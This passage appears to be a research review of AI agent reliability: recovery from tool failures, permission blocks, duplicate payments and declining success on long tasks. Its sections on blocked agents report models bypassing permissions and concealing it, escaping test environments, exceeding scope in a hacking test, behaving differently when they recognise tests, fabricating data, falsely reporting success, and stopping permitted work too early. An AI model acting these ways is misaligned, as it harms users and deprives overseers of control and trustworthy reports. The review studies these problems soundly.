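Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, tested this with 830 questions about databases and 4,450 functions for answering them. Every question can be answered in at least two separate ways, typically with a single function or with a series of them. For example, to find which customers spent more than average, an agent might call one function that lists them, or get the average from one function and pass it to another. The test disables the first suitable function the agent calls and returns a plain message that the function is unavailable and the agent should try a different one.

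When a function failed, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.5% to 38.4% for GPT-4o. Three open models lost similar shares of their accuracy. Larger models scored higher overall but were no better at coping with these failures.

The agents mostly had trouble finding the second route. They had to search for functions by description, and in 53–66% of failures the function they needed never appeared in their search results. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 a list of only three relevant functions, disabling one did little harm. The drop in accuracy also overstates how badly the agents coped with the error. An agent usually starts with the route that is easier for it to find, which leaves the harder one, and some agents would have missed that one even if nothing had failed.

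When Wang and colleagues removed every correct function, Llama 3.3 gave up fairly readily, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying. Both models are now long out of date.

ToolMaze, a June 2026 test by Zhu and colleagues, uses newer models and a wider range of failures. It has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools, such as ones for booking flights or converting currencies. The tasks are divided equally into four groups. In the first, the failing tool has no alternative. In the second, it has a simple substitute. In the third, the agent has to replace one chain of tools with another, and the fourth combines these patterns. Whichever alternative the agent picks first fails, while the others keep working.

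Each task runs once without a failure and once with each of four kinds (explicit or silent, temporary or permanent), which makes 2,000 cases. Temporary failures, such as 429s, clear up after one retry, and permanent ones, such as 403s, never do. Stopping counts as recovery only if there is no way round the failure. Nine models averaged the following recovery rates when their instructions warned them that tools might fail:

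| | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent failure | 27.7% | 17.6% |

For the silent failures, Zhu and colleagues had a model write false results that common sense would expose, such as a negative price or the weather in Tokyo when the agent had asked about Beijing. Agents recovered from few of these failures, which fits with Kraishan's finding that agents often fail to react to wrong content.

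The warning made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of the tasks when no tools failed. When a tool returned a temporary error, it completed 49.0% under ordinary instructions and 75.5% with the warning. The model was evidently able to retry a call but often didn't without the warning. When the temporary failures were silent, the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate from 6.8% to 43.3%.

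GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled permanent errors in opposite ways, which the average for these errors doesn't show. When no other tool would work, GPT-5.5 correctly stopped in 85.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 25.8%. When the agent had to switch to a different chain of tools, GPT-5.5 recovered in 5.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 35.0%. GPT-5.5 apparently stopped whether or not there was another way to finish the task. Someone choosing between them would need to know which situation is more common in their work.

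Zhu and colleagues also argue that larger models are not automatically better at recovery. Across six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in success on tasks without failures, but only 4.9 points in recovery. Six models are weak evidence for such a general claim, because they come from several companies and differ in much more than size.

A flaw in ToolMaze's harness may have lowered some scores. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that when a model requested several tool calls in one reply, the harness ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the conversation, so the model treated the others as having run too. This adds an unintended silent failure, which affects models that often batch calls more than those that rarely do.

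More recent results also suggest that agents have trouble when familiar tools disappear. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) contains 1,588 tasks for a collection of services that changes in six stages, losing some tools and gaining better ones. The best model or harness completed 42.3% of the tasks. The services also have overlapping tools and confusing documentation, so missing tools account for only part of the failures.

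## When an agent is blocked, does it stop, keep trying or exceed its permissions?

When a service refuses permission, an agent can stop and tell the user, look for another way that its permissions allow, or use access that nobody gave it. Using unapproved access is always wrong, but researchers disagree about whether an agent should stop or look for another permitted way.

### Two rules for the same refusal

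When an agent is refused permission during a run, Xu and Wu count the run as recovered only if the agent logs in again and then completes the call. Woo and colleagues instead treat stopping and telling the user as the correct response.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a result. When Xu and Wu's agents learned only that they lacked permission, their recovery rate was 0%, and they ended at least 89% of runs without repairing anything. Under Woo and colleagues' rule, most of those runs would count as correct if the agent also told the user about the problem. Naming the login tool in the error message produced the most recoveries, but it made the agents do worse under Woo and colleagues' rule because they kept calling tools.

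Logging in again is sensible if the agent uses its own credentials and has reason to think they include the permission it needs. Some systems set a session's permissions at login, so an agent whose user has just granted it a new permission must log in again to use it. Xu and Wu's agents reused credentials from earlier in the conversation, so a second login at worst wasted a call. Stopping is sensible if someone deliberately withheld the permission, for example if the online shop's owner has barred the agent from issuing refunds.

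Because ToolMaze gives credit for stopping only when no alternative exists, an agent's total score depends on how many such tasks the test contains. GPT-5.5 was much better at stopping in these cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was better at switching to a different chain of tools. Suppose a test contained only these two kinds of task, and a share $s$ had no solution. With their ToolMaze success rates (GPT-5.5 on the left), the models would tie when

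$$0.857s + 0.052(1-s) = 0.258s + 0.350(1-s)$$

which gives $s \approx 0.33$. GPT-5.5 would win if more than a third of the tasks were impossible and lose if fewer were, although neither model would have changed its behaviour.

### A payment that may have gone through

Retrying can do harm even when the agent has permission. Suppose a shop's agent charges a customer $40. The payment service takes the money, but its reply never arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout. If the agent sends the request again without checking (a blind retry), the customer pays twice. But the agent would see the same timeout if the first request had never reached the service, and if it gave up then, the shop would ship goods that nobody had paid for.

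Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents duplicate an action in this way. Li built six simulated services for jobs such as billing customers, sending email and publishing announcements. A hidden ledger recorded every action that took effect. A duplicate counted even if the agent later undid it, because a refunded double charge is still a double charge. The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models available in September 2026. In the main experiment, these were the shares of runs with a duplicate:

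| What the agent saw | What had happened | Six strongest models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The action took effect but the reply was lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error | The action took effect anyway | 8% | 47% |
| Timeout | The action took effect 90 seconds later | 56% | 70–71% |
| Success | The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

The ninth model, GPT-4.1, completed only part of the experiment, so Li left it out of the combined figures.

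The strongest models almost never repeated an action after a lost reply, because they usually first checked whether it had taken effect. This check fails when the request itself is delayed, because the agent finds no charge and sends the request again, and then both go through. Among the six strongest models, duplicate rates for delayed requests ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 68%. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent gets no warning, which explains why the models all did about equally badly in that case.

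Li proves that checking alone cannot prevent duplicates unless the agent knows how long a request can stay in transit. An agent that finds no trace of a request must eventually resend it, or it would never complete a request that had been lost. Suppose it resends within five minutes. If the original is only delayed and arrives after ten minutes, the agent sees the same evidence during the first five as it would if the request were lost, so it resends and creates a duplicate. In general, an agent that always finishes within a time $T$ when the original is lost will duplicate any request delayed by more than $T + \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the time a new record takes to appear in a lookup.

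Agents that waited before resending usually didn't wait long enough. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute still caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them used lookups that lag by two or three minutes. They allowed for the lag but counted it from the error, not from when the action later took effect. When Li made the software around the agent wait two minutes plus the lag, 99% of runs completed the task without a duplicate. But when delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even allowing for an hour's delay raised the share of such runs to only 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes.

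An idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request, avoids the problem. The service acts on each label only once, so the agent can safely retry the request with the same label. In Li's original setup, only the billing service and one social network accepted keys, so payments were better protected than emails or announcements. When Li let every service accept them, agents attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the retry.

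Some software retries failed requests automatically without telling the model. In Li's tests, this reduced the share of runs that completed the task without a duplicate, from 72% to 50%. The software sent the second request before the model saw any error, so the model had no chance to check first.

### Access that nobody granted

A blocked agent may also exceed its permissions or destroy something in its way. Anthropic reports tests of this behaviour in its system cards, which cover the capabilities and risks of new models. It uses "recklessness" to mean "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task".

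*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of findings from Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that failure rates on one test of destructive actions fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. The card also describes a case where the model worked around a permission and then covered up what it had done. Anthropic was fairly confident that such behaviour came from trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means, not from hidden goals.

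Later models have not eliminated the problem. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. An analysis of its internal activity suggested that it recognised these actions as transgressive while it took them. If so, clearer error messages would probably not be enough to stop it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) describes Opus 5.5 as much less likely than other recent models to exceed its boundaries or do things that are hard to reverse, but gives no rate.

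Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a much higher rate in a hacking test, where Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The model had internet access and ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, so the rate is a poor guide to how often an agent doing office work would exceed its permissions. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that agents had left test environments and entered other systems. Anthropic did so in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and METR investigated OpenAI's case.

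Rates from tests may also be misleading because models increasingly recognise tests. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, a judge model judged that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, so it is unclear whether the model would be more reckless in real use. All of these rates are for Claude models and do not show how agents from OpenAI or Google compare.

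### Reporting the block honestly

An agent that cannot finish a task is still useful if it explains why. Woo and colleagues tested this with a coding agent that had to fetch data from a service and write a result file. When the service refused access, the agent could only write a file by making up the data. It reported the refusal in 50% of runs with Qwen3-32B and 67% with the smaller Qwen3-8B. In the remaining runs, it wrote a fabricated file. When the agent was given a note explaining that retrying would not help and instructing it to inform the user, it reported the refusal in all 12 runs and fabricated nothing. However, each model had only six tasks, and the note gave exact instructions.

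Whether an agent stops can also depend on how the conversation is laid out. In another experiment by Woo and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of unfixable errors when the conversation had the usual format, with the failed call followed by its error message. When the software replaced the failed call with a note describing it, the model stopped only 2% of the time, even though the note told it to inform the user. When the software kept the failed call and added the same note afterwards, the model stopped 100% of the time. Whether this model stopped apparently had little to do with what it judged it was allowed to do.

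Most duplicates in Li's study also went unreported, even with much stronger models. Of the 1,279 runs in the main experiment that produced a duplicate, 90% ended with a report that the task was complete. In 80%, the agent also listed no action as uncertain, although the report had a place for this. Often the agent could not have known about the duplicate, for instance after a double delivery. But after a timeout, it knew that something might have gone wrong, and mentioning this would have let the user check.

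The share of dishonest code summaries from Anthropic's models fell from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, according to the agency Digital Applied (2026). These summaries describe code rather than refused permissions, so it is unclear how far the improvement extends to blocked agents.

### The cost of caution

An agent that stops early needs more human help, but one that never stops may do damage. In Xu and Wu's experiment, GPT-6 Astra often left an expired login to the user although it could have logged in itself. But in Li's experiment, it had the lowest duplicate rate for delayed requests, probably because it was more willing to leave an uncertain action alone. Across all models, agents that never resent a delayed request caused a duplicate in only 1% of runs.

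How cautious an agent should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether a payment went through. Asking the shop's owner would take $5 worth of time, and a double charge would cost $100 in refunds and complaints. The agent should ask rather than resend the request whenever there is more than a 5% chance that the first payment went through. If the action only adds a line to an internal log, the agent should usually just try again.

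Li found no sign that agents are more careful with irreversible actions than with reversible ones. After an ambiguous error, they repeated irreversible actions, such as sending an email, without checking first in 9.6% of cases, compared with 6.3% for reversible actions. The difference could easily be due to chance, but a careful agent would repeat irreversible actions less often.

Agents were more careful when they could not check whether an action had worked. Agents could not look up past posts on one social network in Li's test. There, when an action had taken effect or was about to, the strongest models asked a human in 87% of runs. Duplicates occurred in 13% of these runs, compared with 28–31% for actions that had no keys but could be looked up. In those cases, agents trusted lookups that could not yet show the delayed action. The simulated human always answered correctly after 15 minutes,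 but a real shop owner might not be available.

A safeguard can also make an agent less cautious. Li added software that was supposed to check before repeating any request. For delayed requests, GPT-6 Sol then asked for human help in 3% of runs, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%, because the software couldn't detect requests in transit either.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took far fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7 and also refused far fewer acceptable requests. This suggests that a model can become safer without stopping more often, although refusing a request unnecessarily is not quite the same as giving up at an obstacle.

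### What a test has to record

To tell a justified stop from giving up, researchers must know whether the agent had a permitted way to finish. The same action can deserve a different verdict depending on the answer:

| What the agent did | A permitted way existed | No permitted way existed |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped and reported the block accurately | Gave up too early | Justified stop |
| Kept trying within its permissions | Recovery, if it finished | Wasted effort |
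| Used access that nobody had granted | Violation, even if it finished | Violation, even if it finished |
| Reported success without finishing | False report | False report |

A test therefore has to specify the agent's permissions before the run and establish whether a solution exists within them. Researchers also need the full trajectory, because one agent may be right to stop only by luck, having tried once and been refused, while another may have ruled out every alternative. They need the agent's final message too, so that they can compare it with what happened.

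The final state of the services is not enough to judge an agent's recovery. In Li's comparison of recovery methods, Claude Opus 5.5 completed the task in 100% of runs with a fault but avoided duplicates in only 77%. A test that checked only whether the required payments and posts existed at the end would have passed all of these runs. Li's ledger recorded the duplicates in the other 23%, including any that the agent had already undone.

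Li's test includes no refused permissions, so it cannot show whether agents would bypass a refusal. Impossible tasks help test this, because an agent that appears to complete one must have broken a rule or reported something false. Anthropic added such tasks to its alignment testing for Opus 5.5, and they also appear in the system card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

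## Why does reliability fall as tasks get longer?

Every extra step gives an agent another chance to go wrong, and small chances add up quickly. Suppose the online shop's agent has a 2% chance of a fatal error at each step of moving the website to a new server. It gets through a 100-step job only 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, of the time. If it repairs 90% of those errors, only 0.2% of steps ruin the job, and its success rate rises to 82%. In general, if a job has $n$ steps, each step has an error rate of $e$, and the agent repairs a share $r$ of its errors,

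$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that when an agent is already fairly accurate, small improvements let it complete much longer tasks. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nothing falls below 50% success at 69 steps. At 99.9%, it falls below 50% at 693 steps. Better recovery has the same effect. An agent that repairs 95% of its errors instead of 90% leaves half as many unrepaired, so it can do tasks about twice as long with the same success rate.

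The formula assumes that all steps are equally risky and independent of one another, and that the agent either repairs an error at once or fails. But an agent can also keep working with an unrepaired error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each unrepaired error has a 5% chance per step of ending the run. In this model, an agent that repairs nothing has about a 10% chance of lasting 100 steps. A 25% chance per step of repairing a lingering error raises this to about 60%. An agent can therefore be slow to catch its mistakes and still do well, if most of them take a while to cause harm.

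### A half-life for agents

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate, much as radioactive atoms decay. He measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need for it. If an agent succeeds on half of the tasks that take time $h$, its half-life, then its success rate on tasks of length $t$ is

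$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

An agent with a half-life of 60 minutes would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. The longest task it could complete with probability $p$ is

$$t_p = h\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

By this estimate, an agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes, and would reach 99% only on tasks of about 52 seconds.

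Ord based his model on METR's results for 170 tasks, mostly in software, security and machine learning. The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. Ord's model predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks, which is close given the noisy data. He also drew his curve over METR's results for six AI models, and it appeared to fit about as well as METR's own curve, which needs one more parameter. He did not formally test the fit, and he left open whether the pattern holds for other kinds of task.

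People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, so a constant rate would give them 6% at 12 hours, but they managed more than 20%. People may be better than AI agents at correcting their mistakes. The data also mix people of different ability, and the stronger ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

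An exponential decline in success doesn't by itself show that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes, though Ord takes the constant failure rate as indirect evidence that they do. In the formula at the start of this section, success declines exponentially whether the agent repairs none of its errors or 90% of them, although repairing more of them makes the half-life longer.

### Is the failure rate really constant?

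Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change during a task. In terms of the 50% time $h$, it is

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

If $\kappa = 1$, this is Ord's model. If $\kappa$ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. For an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks, the difference is large:

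| | Constant rate ($\kappa = 1$) | Falling rate ($\kappa = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Success on a four-hour task | 6% | 20% |

These results persuaded Ord, who concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably do not have a constant failure rate. They do better on long tasks than his model predicted and worse on short ones. He calls estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time "deeply uncertain", because METR's curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's but gives an estimate 20 times as high. No one has enough data on very easy tasks to tell which curve is right.

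*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that curves like these cannot show whether the failure rate falls within each task, as Hamilton concludes, or whether the tasks differ from one another. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have a half-life of four hours. The agent would complete 55% of one-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate for all tasks would then predict 30% for two-hour tasks, but the agent would complete 38%, because nearly all its successes would come from the easier kind. The failure rate would appear to fall although it was constant within every task. Ord raised the same possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

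### Where success falls steeply and where it hardly falls

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four groups by how long a person would need, and ran each one three times in each of two harnesses, for 23,392 completed runs. These are the success rates with the simpler harness:

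| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Average of all ten | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

The average drops sharply at first and then levels off, though the small rise at the end could easily be chance. For the best models, the decline is far gentler than a constant failure rate would produce. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9% of the tasks in the shortest group. Even if each of those tasks took the full five minutes, a two-hour task would be 24 times as long, so a constant failure rate would reduce its success rate to 0.929²⁴, or 17%, compared with the 79.8% it actually achieved.

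Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than independent errors would predict, but their results support this for only some models. They assume that a task of 30 to 120 minutes has about four times as many steps as a short one, so the predicted success rate is the short-task rate to the fourth power. Eight of the ten models did at least as well as predicted, including DeepSeek V3, which succeeded on 84.8% of the longer tasks against a predicted 74%. Qwen3 30B did worse, with 22.2% against a predicted 33%. The claim fits better for some weaker models between the two shortest groups of tasks. Mistral Nemo fell from 53.5% to 12.1%, when independent errors would have left it at 29%.

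The type of work made more difference than its length. The average score for software engineering, on a 0-to-1 scale with partial credit, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45–60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because a model can read a long report in one go, while a software task of the same length needs 15–25. Human working time is therefore a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to fail.

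Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, counted the steps directly in 10,664 runs of nine models on four artificial tasks, such as keeping track of account balances. A constant chance of failure per step described the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The clearest exception was the task most like an agent's usual work, following a hidden chain in which each tool call reveals only the next link. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links, 87% of the time with eight and 13% with 16. At a constant failure rate, 87% for eight links would imply 76% for 16. All the scores on this task are multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 runs, but a drop that large is unlikely to be chance.

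In Mittal's long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Hamilton found the opposite, a falling failure rate, but early errors have severe consequences in Mittal's tasks, whereas agents can often try again in METR's. Mittal also uses the results to predict success on well-known benchmarks, but the figures do not follow from the stated method. An average step accuracy of 0.61 would give a 2% success rate over eight steps, not the paper's 42%. The 42% may be an average of separate predictions, including some for tasks on which a model hardly ever failed.

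*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) also found sudden drops. Its test, HORIZON, lengthens ordinary tasks by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together. In most areas, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet still performed well after small extensions, but their performance collapsed once tasks passed a certain length. That length was very short for web tasks and longer for operating system and database tasks, so the number of steps agents can handle depends on the type of task.

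All of these models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and most do not reason in writing before they act. But somewhat newer reasoning models also do worse on longer tasks than on shorter ones. *OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026), which tests work across several computer applications, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of tasks that take a person 137–163 minutes.

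### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

The simple formula assumes that the chance of success at each step doesn't depend on earlier steps, but the model chooses each action with its earlier mistakes still in the conversation. A model learns in training to continue text plausibly, and after a series of errors, another error is plausible. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning.

Sinha and colleagues tested models with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. On each turn, it is given one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of the small ones, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy fell from turn to turn even though each addition was scored against the model's own previous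 total, so earlier errors were not counted again.

To find out why, the researchers edited the models' earlier answers. When all 99 earlier answers were correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect on turn 100, so the length of the conversation was not the problem. Accuracy on turn 100 fell as the researchers replaced more of the earlier answers with wrong ones, and larger models were just as susceptible as smaller ones. But Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

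Reasoning does not always give this protection. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems, each with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check those solutions first. On one set of competition mathematics problems, a single wrong solution lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65% to 41% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 52% to 18%. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. In a number puzzle, the models' answers were closer in structure to the wrong solution when they had been shown it than when they had not.

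This is a harder test than running totals, because the wrong solution contains reasoning that the model can reuse. It is also more like a failed repair, where an agent has written out a mistaken explanation of why a website won't start and has to think of another. The strongest models in the study had much smaller drops. GPT-5 lost at most about six points on any set of problems, and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about four.

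Sinha and colleagues reviewed labelled failures of real agents on three tests and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They counted any run in which earlier errors led the agent to misjudge its progress or blame the wrong cause, a broad definition that includes failures with other explanations. Other evidence is also hard to interpret. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a GPT-4 coding agent that eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits, but with only 57.2% once an edit had failed. Edits that fail once are probably harder, which could also explain the drop. In *When to Intervene?*, agents that had recovered from one error went on to recover from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. The agents may have learned from the first repair, or they may simply be good at fixing that type of error.

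Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, ran a controlled experiment with newer models. They took 319 unfinished runs of a planning task in which an agent had saved a wrong value, such as the wrong venue for one day of a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from copies of the same saved state, but with different histories:

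| What the history said about the error | Next values filled in correctly |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% |
| Unchanged, plus a note with no useful information | 51% |
| Unchanged, plus a note that identified the error and gave the right value | 66% |
| Edited to show that the agent had saved the right value | 44% |

The edited history did harm because the plan still contained the wrong venue and the agent had less reason to go back to it. This suggests that seeing an error was not the main problem. However, nearly two-thirds of the harm came from other values in the plan, which Pakhomov and colleagues cannot fully explain. Most of the benefit of the truthful note came from the one value it corrected, so the experiment doesn't show that agents became more accurate in general.

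A false report of success can hurt performance in the same way. In another part of the experiment, the agent's change to a database had not taken effect. The two models completed 45% of tasks when the history recorded this failure and 28% when it recorded the change as successful. Agents also make false reports of success without any manipulation. In the original runs of the planning task, agents using Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna declared the job complete 1,074 times, and in 393 of those cases the plan still contained a wrong value.

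For current reasoning models, an error left in the files or the database is probably a bigger threat than the agent's memory of making it. Recovery-Bench is evidence against this, since its agents did worst when they had the full record of a failed attempt, but those models date from 2025.

### Lost goals and repetition

HORIZON sorts failures into seven types. Wang and colleagues regard three of them as mainly a problem of long tasks:

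| Type of failure | Example | Mainly in long tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails for lack of permission, and the agent continues as if it had worked | No |
| Instruction | Told to change all file permissions except the user's own, the agent changes every file | No |
| False assumption | The agent assumes that every table has a column for the creation date | No |
| Planning | The agent deletes the backup before it has finished copying the data | No |
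| Forgetting | Told never to touch the payment tables, the agent later proposes deleting an index on them | Yes |
| Accumulated error | An early table wrongly includes deleted records, and every later analysis uses it | Yes |
| Memory limit | Notes about who owns which files drop out of the conversation because it has become too long | Yes |

An agent can forget an instruction that is still in the text the model receives, which is different from reaching the memory limit. For example, a shopping agent filtered for new products as instructed, but after many pages of browsing it added a refurbished one to the basket.

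A judge model assigned the failure types. Its labels matched one human's on 40 failed runs (kappa 0.84) more closely than two human experts' labels matched each other (0.61). Three of the seven types, forgetting, memory limits and false assumptions, together made up 27.5% of failures. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but their main breakdown is by subject area rather than task length, so it is weak evidence for that conclusion.

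Khanal and colleagues tested a harness that let agents write notes and showed them the notes on every turn. On tasks of more than 30 minutes, the harness lowered the scores of six models and made little difference to the other four. Notes should help if forgetting causes most failures on long tasks, so this result makes forgetting less likely to be the main cause. It doesn't rule forgetting out, because writing notes also uses up steps.

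Mittal also compared the effect of more steps with that of more text, and found that success fell faster when the history was shortened but the number of steps stayed the same. In Sinha and colleagues' addition task, however, dropping old turns improved accuracy. The results are compatible because the addition task requires only the latest total, so removing old turns mostly removes old mistakes. An agent configuring a server may still need what it learned 50 steps earlier.

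An agent can also gradually start pursuing a different goal while its instructions are still in view. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) follows up an earlier experiment in which several agents drifted from their goals in simulated stock trading, mainly because they continued the pattern of their own recent actions. Drift would then be similar to self-conditioning, except that agents would carry over their earlier behaviour rather than their errors.

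Exact repetition ended many runs in 2023 but has become rarer. In NetConfArena, the DeepSeek models almost never repeated an action. Newer agents are more likely to try one variation after another of an approach that will not work. Khanal and colleagues tried to detect runs in which the agent's behavior breaks down by looking for a sudden increase in the variety of tools it uses. They found these "meltdowns" in 19% of DeepSeek V3's longest tasks and in almost none of the weaker models' runs, and concluded that strong models attempt more ambitious strategies. The measure is questionable because its threshold is equivalent to using at least four different tools in five calls, which an agent does in routine work when it lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs a test. The measure would also miss any agent stuck on a single tool.

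### Longer tasks are often harder

*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a post by a contributor to METR's research, explains that METR avoids long tasks that split easily into short ones, such as a set of ten short mathematics problems. The long tasks it uses may therefore require more judgement, specialised knowledge or planning than short ones. They also require an agent to budget its time, and models are poor at estimating how long their own work takes and tend to persist with failing approaches.

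This undermines the usual reading of the half-life model, in which a long task is a series of short ones and failing any of them means failing the whole task. If the short tasks within longer ones are also harder, success will fall with length even if errors never accumulate. Some of the results from Khanal and colleagues fit this explanation. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first part of the task in 1% of its runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. The researchers attribute this increase to errors that persist from step to step, but the first part of the longer tasks may simply have been harder.

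Longer tasks taken from real work are usually also harder. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes separating length from difficulty with programming tasks in which the number of dependent stages and the difficulty of each stage can be varied independently. The running-total task used by Sinha and colleagues already holds difficulty constant, and accuracy still fell as the task got longer, so harder content cannot fully explain the decline in models that answer without reasoning.

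For the strongest models, reliability may fall mostly because longer tasks are more likely to include a step that is too hard for the model. When Sinha and colleagues asked reasoning models to add up a long list in a single turn, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one per 10,000 steps, a rate that would cause only 5% of 500-step tasks to fail. Yet its successor, GPT-5.5, failed more than three-quarters of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. Operating several applications surely causes more slips than addition does, but probably not enough to explain so large a gap. Many of those tasks must contain at least one step that the model could not do reliably, however few steps came before it.

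## How is autonomy expressed as a length of human work?

The evaluation group METR measures how well an AI agent handles long tasks by its time horizon, which is the length of task that METR predicts the agent will complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need to do the work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

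### From human times to a horizon

METR starts by timing how long tasks take professionals it hires in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people take one, two and four hours, METR treats it as a two-hour task. For the original study, Kwa and colleagues collected over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. They estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

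The tasks took people between one second and 30 hours. Picking out the shell script from a list of four file names took three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and greatly speeding up a program for testing trading strategies took eight hours.

Agents then attempt the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent now gets six independent runs per task, down from about eight in the original study. A program scores each run as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, a run passes if it reaches a level based on human performance.

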